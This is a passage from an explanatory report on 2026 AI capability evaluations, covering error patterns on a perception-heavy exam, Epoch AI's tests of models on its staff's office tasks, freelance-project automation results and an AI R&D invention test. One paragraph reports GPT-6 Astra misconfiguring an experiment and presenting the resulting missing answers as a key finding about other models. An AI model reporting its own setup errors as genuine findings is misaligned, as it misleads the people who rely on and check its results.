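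The strict score also shows that the best models' mistakes are concentrated in certain families. Each family has 16 answers, from four tries at each of four versions. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of its answers would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, and the best models did much better than that. Even in the families where they make mistakes, they are usually right. If 3% of all answers are wrong and the wrong ones all fall within 14% of the families, about four in five answers in those families are still correct.

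The models seem to have the skill but use it unreliably, since a model with no relevant training would rarely be right this often. Testing a model once on each kind of task will miss many such weaknesses. If a model fails one time in five, a single test misses the problem 80% of the time, and ten tests miss it about 11% of the time.

Most of the remaining errors come from perception. Questions that depend on seeing accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved those answers far less than it improved answers about text and symbols. If a model mistakes a shadow for steam, counting the mugs carefully won't correct that mistake. Driving systems that write out their reasons may have the same problem, although the exam tested general-purpose models without tools, and a tool that enlarges part of a picture might help.

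Models fail more often on this exam than on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. The exam is better evidence of where models fail and how consistently.

### Office work that staff would accept

In office work, an agent often has to decide for itself what a good result looks like. The research group Epoch AI tested this with its own staff's tasks. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no human help.

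Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models each met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) followed in November and covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

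A score of 82% can still mean that every piece of work needs correction. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about one time in seven. Complete success is also less likely on Epoch's test because Epoch leaves out tasks that models can already do. Before publishing the October results, for example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

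The most informative failure came from an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who checked the runs would soon have found the real cause. Lack of coverage is an unlikely explanation, because length limits are a routine part of such experiments. A failure of perception is also unlikely, because the model reported that the answers were missing. It failed to consider that its own setup might have caused the result, which is a failure of reasoning. This differs from leaving a known obstacle out of a report, because the model misinterpreted the problem rather than omitting it.

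The failures in November were similar. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits what a built-in procedure could achieve. A harness can make a model review and revise its work repeatedly, but the review will not help much if the model already rates its first draft above a professional's. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the game showed when a prediction was wrong.

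The coverage view offers another explanation for the same failures. Developers can check programs and calculations automatically, so practice tasks of those kinds are easy to create. It is harder to check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running. In the October round, the leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which fits this explanation. But when Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style, the model still produced a cluttered chart. Further training on such judgements might work better than samples in the input, but Epoch did not test this.

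The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. People judged whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the test's launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, about twice the share for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better harnesses, so training does not account for all of the improvement.

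Agents have more trouble when nobody can show them a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique for training AI models that would match one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique. The test has used only one technique so far, and matching a discovery that merited a research paper is a demanding standard. Still, the agents could write code, run experiments and measure the results, so the hard part was deciding what to try.
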